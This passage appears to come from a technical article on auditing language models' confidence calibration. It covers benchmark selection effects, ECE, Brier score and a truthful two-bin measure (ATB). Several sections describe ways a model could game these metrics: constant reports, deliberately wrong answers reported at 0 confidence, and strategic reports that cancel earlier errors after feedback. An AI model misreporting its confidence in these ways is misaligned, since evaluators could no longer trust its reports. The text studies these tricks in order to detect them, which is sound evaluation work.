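Selection can also raise the error. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields. It was intended to exclude questions that existing models could answer, so the low scores are partly by design. It also reports each model's root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. With the same bins, RMS calibration error is at least as large as ECE.

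A simple model shows what the filter does to calibration. Assume that the candidate questions have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the organizers keep a question only if k independent attempts at it all fail. The average success probability of the remaining questions is then

1 / (k + 2)

A model that reports 0.5 on every candidate has an ECE of zero before the filter. After a filter with one attempt, the average success rate is one third and the ECE is 0.17. With four attempts, the average is one sixth and the ECE is 0.33. The filter raises the ECE of models whose reports don't follow difficulty, but not that of a model that knows and reports each question's success probability, because earlier failures don't change the probability that a new attempt succeeds.

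Filtering candidates by a model's own answers can be unfair to a model that gives the same answer every time. If such a model reports 0.8 and is right on 80 percent of the candidates, the filter keeps only the 20 percent it got wrong. Its accuracy on those is zero and its ECE is 0.80, although it was calibrated on the full set. Other models that make the same mistakes are affected almost as badly. The organizers note that repeated attempts can differ, so real models lie somewhere between the two cases.

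Errors in the answer key make overconfidence look worse. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If so, a model that answered all of these questions correctly and reported a confidence of 1 would appear to have a calibration error of about 0.30. The filter may have increased the share of faulty keys, because a right answer to a question with a wrong key counts as a failure, which helps the question survive. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the questions and tested eight models on the original and revised versions, so readers can see separately how the faulty questions affected accuracy and calibration error.

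Still, the filter and the faulty answer keys cannot account for very high confidence. Scale, a company that maintains a leaderboard for the benchmark, published these results for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Right answers | Mean confidence | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

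From o1 to o3, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy fell by 50 points. Lower confidence accounts for 38 of them and higher accuracy for 12, so o3's reports did improve. (RMS error can't be lower than this difference when both cover the same answers, but for three of the four models it is lower by two or three points. The two figures must come from slightly different answers or methods.)

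Without the mean confidence, a change in calibration error is much harder to interpret. The Wikipedia article also lists Scale's results from February 2026, in which Llama 4 Maverick answered 5.7 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 83 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9 percent correctly and had an error of 50 percent. Gemini's error is 33 points lower and its accuracy is 40 points higher, so the higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement even if Gemini was no less confident.

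A low calibration error is also easier to reach on a hard question set. In the extreme case, given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0 percent has a calibration error of zero. Park and colleagues' results include a similar case. Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.42 percent of the AIME problems, and after calibration the grader of its solutions had an ECE of 0.0041. A grader that always returned 0 would have done about as well. On MATH-500, the same calibrated grader had an ECE of 0.094.

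### Fix the set, then divide it

Choosing the questions before testing the model prevents a developer from dropping inconvenient ones afterwards. The evaluator should record the list, the bins and the rule for unreadable responses together. A fixed list can still be easy, and a public one can end up in training data, which makes the model's accuracy on it a poor guide to its accuracy on new questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* keeps a private set of questions to detect this. According to Scale Labs, the organizers cut the public list from 2,700 questions to 2,500 before it became final, after comments from the community and the removal of questions that a search could answer.

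When a model declines some questions, the evaluator can either ask for its answer and confidence anyway, so that every question is scored, or publish coverage next to the ECE. The answer is needed because without it there is no outcome to compare with the confidence.

The next step is to compute the error separately by subject and difficulty. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) covers six subject areas whose questions follow the same template but differ in difficulty. It weights the six areas equally so that the easy ones don't dominate the average and hide poor calibration in the hard ones. Equal weights keep an area from counting more because it has more questions, but a developer can still lower the average error by adding an easy area. If Ma and colleagues had included a sixth set with the same error as MATH-500, the untrained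 model's average would have been 0.38 instead of 0.435.

The difficulty labels must not depend on the outcomes being scored. If an evaluator calls a question hard whenever the model got it wrong, an honest model that always reports 0.8 has an ECE of 0.80 on the hard questions and 0.20 on the easy ones. Labels can come from human ratings, the school level of an exam, or earlier runs of other models.

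One-sided errors, such as Ma and colleagues' positive calibration error, and the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which ECE does not. Neither detects the problem in the padding example, because mean confidence equals accuracy in the only bin. Positive calibration error is also zero for a model that always reports 0 confidence, however many answers it gets right.

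A stricter requirement is *multicalibration*. The evaluator lists groups of questions in advance, which may overlap, and requires the model to be calibrated within each group. This means that for every reported value v, the average signed gap of the reports of v in that group must be close to zero. If one group contains the ten sure questions from the padding example and another contains the ten doubtful ones, the model fails in both, with average gaps of −0.2 and +0.2. If the only groups are algebra and geometry and each contains five questions of both kinds, the model passes, because errors can still cancel within a group.

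Dividing the questions into smaller groups leaves less room for cancellation but takes far more data. In a group of 25 honest reports of 0.8, the share of right answers differs from 0.8 by an average of 0.06 by chance. With five reports, the average difference is 0.13. If the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* covered 50 fields evenly, and the reports in each field were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold only five reports. Dividing questions by five subjects, four levels of difficulty and ten bins makes 200 cells, and 100 reports in each would take 20,000 questions.

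Dividing the set until each group holds one report does not solve the problem either, because it brings back the absolute gap |c − y|, which favours reports of 0 or 1. An evaluator can get more outcomes by repeating the attempt, as Park and colleagues do for unfinished solutions. They let the model continue from the same point many times and use the share of correct results to estimate the true probability. They can then compare each report with its own estimate, so errors on different questions no longer cancel. This works for a question or an unfinished solution, but not for a finished answer, because that answer is either right or wrong and repeating the attempt produces a different one.

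## Audit the trained model

A developer who has trained a model with the negative Brier score as its confidence reward can use a list of questions to check whether the model reports its confidence honestly, but neither the mean Brier score nor ECE is enough alone. A perfectly calibrated model usually has a Brier score above zero, however many questions it answers, and a model can lower its ECE on a finite set by reporting the same confidence for every question.

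An audit doesn't have to reward individual reports, so it can use a metric computed over the whole set of reports. The metric must still be lowest when the reports are honest, because otherwise a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest error could keep one that misreports its confidence.

Haghtalab and colleagues compare measures on three properties. A measure is *complete* if the expected error of calibrated reports becomes negligible as the set grows, and *sound* if the error of miscalibrated reports does not. It is *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities minimizes expected error. Truthfulness alone is not enough, since a measure that always returns zero is truthful. In their comparison, the Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, while ECE is complete and sound but not truthful.

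### Two bins and a moving boundary

Hartline and colleagues constructed the first measure with all three properties, for models that give all their reports before seeing any outcome. They call it *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB). To compute it, choose a cut q between 0 and 1 and separate the reports below q from the rest. Let L be the total signed gap of the reports below the cut and R the total of the others. Then

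ATB = average over all q of (L² + R²) / N²

The calculation needs no random draws, because L and R change only when q passes a report. The table shows it for the ten reports in the first section.

| Position of the cut | L | R | L² + R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 | 1.48 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.8 | +1.8 | 3.88 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | −0.2 | +1.2 | 1.48 |
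| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 to 1 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Weighting each row by the width of its interval gives 1.748, and dividing by 10² gives an ATB of 0.0175.

ATB averages over every position of the cut, so no single boundary matters much. Lowering report 5 from 0.51 to 0.50 moved it across a bin boundary and reduced the ECE from 0.251 to 0.15. The same change reduces ATB only from 0.0142 to 0.0139.

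ATB is hard to interpret as the size of an error because it uses squares. Hartline and colleagues also define a version with |L| + |R| in place of the squares and N in place of N², which equals 0.15 for the ten reports. They prove that this version is always between one third and three times the *distance to calibration*, roughly the smallest average change that would make the reports calibrated. This version is not truthful, so it is useful for describing an error but not for choosing between models.

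### Why honest reports have the lowest expected error

The truthfulness of ATB follows from a lemma about its expected value. If the true probabilities are p and the outcomes are independent,

expected ATB = (ATB computed with p in place of y) + (1/N²) × sum of p(1 − p)

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when every report equals its true probability. The second term is the variance of the share of right answers, which the reports do not affect. Therefore, no set of reports can have a lower expected error than the honest set.

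To prove the lemma, we fix a cut. The total gap on one side is the sum of c − p, which is fixed, plus the sum of p − y, which is noise with mean zero. The expected square of the total is the square of the fixed part plus the variance of the noise. When outcomes are independent, their variances add, so each report contributes p(1 − p) to the side it falls on. Moving a report to the other side moves its variance too, so the total variance over both sides stays the same.

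ECE lacks this property because pooling all reports in one bin can never raise it. With squares, pooling lowers the error only when L and R have opposite signs. If L is 3 and R is −2, then L² + R² is 13 and the pooled square, (L + R)², is 1. If R is +2 instead, L² + R² is still 13 but the pooled square is 25. For honest reports the two cases balance on average, so pooling gains nothing.

The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the size of the bin, which can give honest reports a higher expected error than a constant report. Suppose 50 answers have a true probability of 0.9 and 50 have 0.1. With honest reports, each of the two occupied bins adds 0.09/100, for an expected error of 0.0018. If the model reports 0.5 for everything, only one bin is occupied and the expected error is 0.0009. Hartline and colleagues leave out the division, and their lemma then holds for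 any binning rule that depends on the reports and not on the outcomes. As an alternative to a moving cut, they sort the reports and put equal numbers in each bin.

Truthful measures don't always detect miscalibration. With a single bin, the squared total is truthful, but it can be zero for a badly miscalibrated model whose gaps cancel. Hartline and colleagues prove that averaging over the cut between bins makes the two-bin measure sound.

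The lemma also gives a baseline for the measured ATB. If the ten reports in the table were true probabilities, their expected ATB would be the sum of c(1 − c) divided by 100, which is 0.0170. The measured value of 0.0175 is almost the same, so these ten reports give no evidence of miscalibration, even though their ECE is 0.26.

The auditor should publish the measured value and the baseline side by side, rather than only the excess, because subtracting the baseline makes the measure untruthful. The baseline is largest for reports near 0.5, so a model can increase the amount subtracted by moving its reports toward that value. If all other reports are honest, a model minimizes its expected excess on an answer with true probability p by reporting (1 + 2p)/4, which is 0.7 when p is 0.9.

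As with any squared bin total, one report can still lower ATB by offsetting errors in other reports, so ATB is suitable for auditing a model but not for rewarding individual reports.

### One hundred questions

Suppose an auditor draws 100 questions at random from a large pool. The model has a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on half of the pool and a 0.1 probability on the other half. If it reports these probabilities honestly, its expected ATB is 100 × 0.09/100² = 0.0009. If it reports 0.5 every time, its total gap is 50 minus the number of right answers, which has a variance of 25, so its expected ATB is 25/100² = 0.0025.

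Suppose the auditor instead chooses exactly 50 questions of each kind. The honest model's expected ATB is still 0.0009. The constant model's total gap still averages zero, but the mix of easy and hard questions no longer varies, so the variance of the number of right answers falls to 9. The constant model's expected ATB is therefore also 0.0009.

The whole 0.0016 difference in the random draw came from variation in the number of easy questions, which the constant model's reports don't track. Hartline and colleagues prove that honest reports are the only minimizer when the questions are a random sample. When the questions are fixed, honest reports are still a minimizer, but so are any other reports calibrated on that list, including a constant report equal to the list's average probability. Balancing the list by difficulty therefore removes the variation that lets an auditor detect the constant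 model.

Computing ATB separately for each difficulty level distinguishes the constant report from honest reports. On the 50 easy questions, the constant report has a total gap of about −20 and an expected ATB of 0.16, compared with 0.0018 for honest reports.

The timid model, which reports 0.8 and 0.2 on these questions, has an expected ATB of 0.0040 on 100 random questions, which is worse than the constant model's 0.0025. For N questions, the expected ATB is 0.003 + 0.097/N for the timid model and 0.25/N for the constant model, so the timid model does better on sets of up to 50 questions and worse on larger ones. The constant model does better on large sets because ATB is designed to detect miscalibration, and the constant model has none.

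This ranking explains why a truthful calibration measure seemed impossible. Hartline and colleagues cite Lambert's 2011 result that a truthful error measure must fall as a report moves closer to the truth. The timid reports are between the constant reports and the honest ones, which are both calibrated, but a sound measure has to give the timid reports a higher error than either. Hartline and colleagues resolve the conflict by assuming that outcomes are independent. Lambert's result concerns mixtures of beliefs, and if outcomes are independent under each of two beliefs, they are usually not independent under a mixture of the two.

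That assumption can fail in an ordinary benchmark. Suppose ten questions concern the same passage, and the model has a 0.9 probability of understanding it and getting all ten right, but otherwise misreads it and gets all ten wrong. Ten honest reports of 0.9 have an expected ATB of 0.090. If the model instead reports 0.85 on five questions and 0.95 on the other five, the expected ATB falls to 0.086, because some cuts separate the two groups. At those cuts, the groups' errors are squared separately, which leaves out the correlation between them. An auditor can avoid this by scoring one response per question and one question per passage.

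### Several possible answers

On a multiple-choice question, a model can give a probability for each option instead of one confidence for its answer. In *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025) study two ways to apply a binary measure to such reports. One is classwise scoring, which averages the measure over the options. If the binary measure is truthful, the average is too, because reports that minimize the expected error for every option also minimize the average.

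The more common method scores only the option with the highest reported probability. As described earlier, an unlikely label can have a lower expected error than a likely one, and a model can exploit this by reporting false probabilities. Suppose the four options have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 on each of n questions. Honest reports put the first option on top, and the expected squared calibration error is 0.25/n. If a model instead reports 0.25 for all four options, and the program breaks the tie in favour of an option with a true probability of 0.25, that option's confidence is exactly right. The expected error falls to 0.1875/n, but accuracy also falls by half.

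The penalty that Lu and colleagues add to repair this is the share of wrong answers divided by n. An answer with probability p of being right then contributes

p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 1 − p²

to the expected total, before division by n². This falls as p rises, so the best choice is the most likely option, reported honestly. In the example, the honest reports now have an expected error of 0.75/n and the uniform ones 0.94/n. The added term disappears as n grows, so the corrected measure still approaches zero for calibrated reports.

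The correction matters for any model that writes its own answers. A free-text answer has no fixed list of options, and the auditor sees only one confidence, for the answer the model chose. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0 has an ATB of zero, but its corrected error is 1/N. An honest model whose answers are each right with probability 0.9 has a corrected error of 0.19/N.

Lu and colleagues also tested how much the number of bins matters. They saved image classifiers at many points during training, ranked these checkpoints by calibration error, then ranked them again using a different number of bins. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders for one small classifier. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and negative if it tends to reverse.

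| Measure | 20 and 5 bins | 2,000 and 20 bins | 2,000 and 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the top answer | 0.66 | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Squared error of the top answer, corrected | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Classwise squared error | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The ranking of checkpoints under ECE depends heavily on the number of bins. The classwise measure is far more stable. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that, for calibrated reports, its expected value is the Brier score divided by a constant, whatever the bins. The corrected top-answer measure is also truthful, yet its rankings with 5 and with 2,000 bins are very different. Truthfulness concerns the expected error of honest reports, so it doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of checkpoints that are all slightly wrong. The models tested were classifiers with 100 fixed categories, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

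### Reports followed by feedback

All the guarantees so far require the model to give its reports before it sees any outcome. An agent that runs a test after each attempt, or a model that takes a graded quiz in one long conversation, can adjust later reports based on earlier results.

Suppose a model predicts 100 fair coin flips, reports 0.5 each time, and 45 come up heads. The total signed gap is 50 − 45 = +5. The model then predicts ten events that are certain to happen, and it assigns them probability 1. An honest model reports that 1, which adds no gap and leaves an ECE of 5/110 = 0.045. A strategic model reports 0.5 for them as well, like the forecaster in the blocks of three described earlier. Each of these reports adds −0.5, which brings the total gap, ECE and ATB to zero. Only the Brier score is worse than the honest model's, at 0.25 instead of 0.227.

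In the lemma for ATB, the sum of c − p in each bin is fixed because the reports don't depend on the outcomes. Here the ten false reports depend on the first 100 outcomes and cancel the noise in them.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this kind of repair works even when no event is certain, for any independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They measure smooth calibration error, summed over N reports rather than averaged. The error of honest reports grows in proportion to √N, while a strategic forecaster can keep the error down to a power of log N.

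Their remedy is the *subsampled smooth calibration error*, which is the average smooth calibration error over random subsets that include each report with probability one half. The strategic model can make the gaps cancel over the full set, but not over every subset. In the coin example, the smooth error of the full set is 5 for the honest model and 0 for the strategic one. Subsampling changes these values to about 2.9 and 2.1, so the strategic model still gains, but much less. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error under this measure is never more than a constant factor above the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

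An impossibility result that Gokul and colleagues published in August 2026 shows that the factor can't be exactly 1 for a complete and sound measure. Their proof compares two kinds of record. In the calibrated one, the model always reports 0.5 and the outcomes are fair coin flips. The miscalibrated one has the same outcomes, but the model reports 1 before every outcome of 1 and 0.5 before every outcome of 0. A measure that detects miscalibration must give the second record a higher expected error once there are enough reports.

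Suppose we change the first record into the second, one position at a time. The expected error rises overall, so it must rise at some step. At that step, the records differ only in the report attached to an outcome of 1, which is 0.5 before the change and 1 after it. So after some history, reporting 0.5 for an event that is certain to happen gives a lower expected error than honestly reporting 1. Gokul and colleagues then build a forecasting problem in which this history occurs with positive probability. In that problem, a forecaster who reports 0.5 at that point and is honest everywhere else has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

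For N reports, the gain is guaranteed to be at least 2^(2−N)/N times the difference between the two records' expected errors. With 20 reports, that minimum is about two ten-millionths of the difference. The gains under ECE and ATB are much larger, as the coin example shows.

Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are almost exactly truthful. They subtract a threshold from the smooth calibration error, set negative results to zero, and add the mean Brier score with a small weight. The threshold removes the error that ordinary chance produces, so the model has no calibration error to reduce after a run like 45 heads. The Brier term penalizes every false report. Both the threshold and the weight shrink as N grows.

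This makes the audit less sensitive. If both equal N^(−1/4), one of the choices their theorem allows, the threshold is 0.1 for 10,000 reports. The timid model's smooth calibration error of 0.03 would stay below the threshold until there were about 1.2 million reports. With a threshold that shrinks faster, the audit would detect the model sooner, but the guarantee would be weaker. For most audits, it is simpler to ask every question in a fresh conversation and record all reports before grading any answer. The model then has no feedback to exploit, and ATB is truthful again.

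### The audit procedure

Before testing any version of the model, the auditor randomly draws questions of the kind the model will face in use. The untrained and trained models both answer every question in fresh conversations, and grading starts only after all reports are in. The auditor then publishes accuracy, mean Brier score, ATB with its baseline, and ECE with the average signed gap in each bin. Each measure misses something, and the next table shows four of them for the pool of easy and hard questions, using the expected ATB for 100 random questions and the ECE for an unlimited set.

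| Way of answering and reporting | Accuracy | Mean Brier score | ECE | ATB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Timid: 0.8 and 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0040 |
| Always 0.9 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.1625 |
| Deliberately wrong, always 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only accuracy reveals the flaw in the model in the last row. But accuracy does not depend on the confidence reports, and it is identical across the first four rows. If the model may decline questions, the auditor also needs to measure coverage.

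An auditor can detect the constant model by comparing its mean Brier score with a(1 − a), the score of a report that always equals the overall accuracy a. Here that baseline is 0.25. A model that does no better than the baseline has not distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score does not distinguish the timid model from an honest model with true probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, because their scores are almost the same.

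ATB distinguishes the two models. On 1,000 random questions, its expected value is 0.0031 for the timid model and 0.0001 for the honest 0.89 model. To judge whether a measured value is high, the auditor can treat every report as a true probability, draw a set of outcomes from those probabilities and compute ATB. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range that calibrated reports would produce by chance. If only ten of the thousand simulated values are at least as high as the measured one, miscalibration is a much better explanation than luck.

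Hartline and colleagues describe a cruder test that needs no simulation and flags a model if its measured ATB on N questions exceeds 1/N. Calibrated reports have an expected ATB of at most 1/(4N), so the test flags them no more than a quarter of the time. The timid model's expected ATB exceeds 1/N only with more than about 300 questions. Hartline and colleagues also prove that no test can reliably detect smooth calibration errors much smaller than 1/√N, so passing a test on 100 questions rules out only large errors.

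The best reason to keep ECE in the audit is that the signed gaps in its bins show whether reports are too high or too low, and at which confidence levels. ATB shows neither. The auditor should fix the bins in advance and should not use ECE to choose between checkpoints, because a model with cruder reports can have a lower ECE.

The model writes different answers before and after training, and higher accuracy alone can improve its Brier score and ECE. The auditor can have both versions state their confidence in the same fixed set of answers, so that any difference in Brier score comes from the reports. This test only supplements the main comparison, because a model may judge another version's answers differently from its own.

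No measure in the audit can make up for a bad choice of questions. Truthfulness concerns different reports on the same questions, and it doesn't make values from different lists comparable. In the padding example, the ten doubtful answers reported at 0.8 have an expected ATB of 0.064. Adding the ten certain answers, also reported at 0.8, lowers it to 0.006, the same value that honest reports on all twenty questions would have. On a random sample from a pool with equal numbers of both kinds, honest reports would do only slightly better than a constant 0.8, with an expected ATB of 0.006 against 0.008. The auditor should therefore also publish every measure by subject and difficulty level. In the example, this would show an expected ATB of 0.064 for the doubtful answers and 0.04 for the certain ones.
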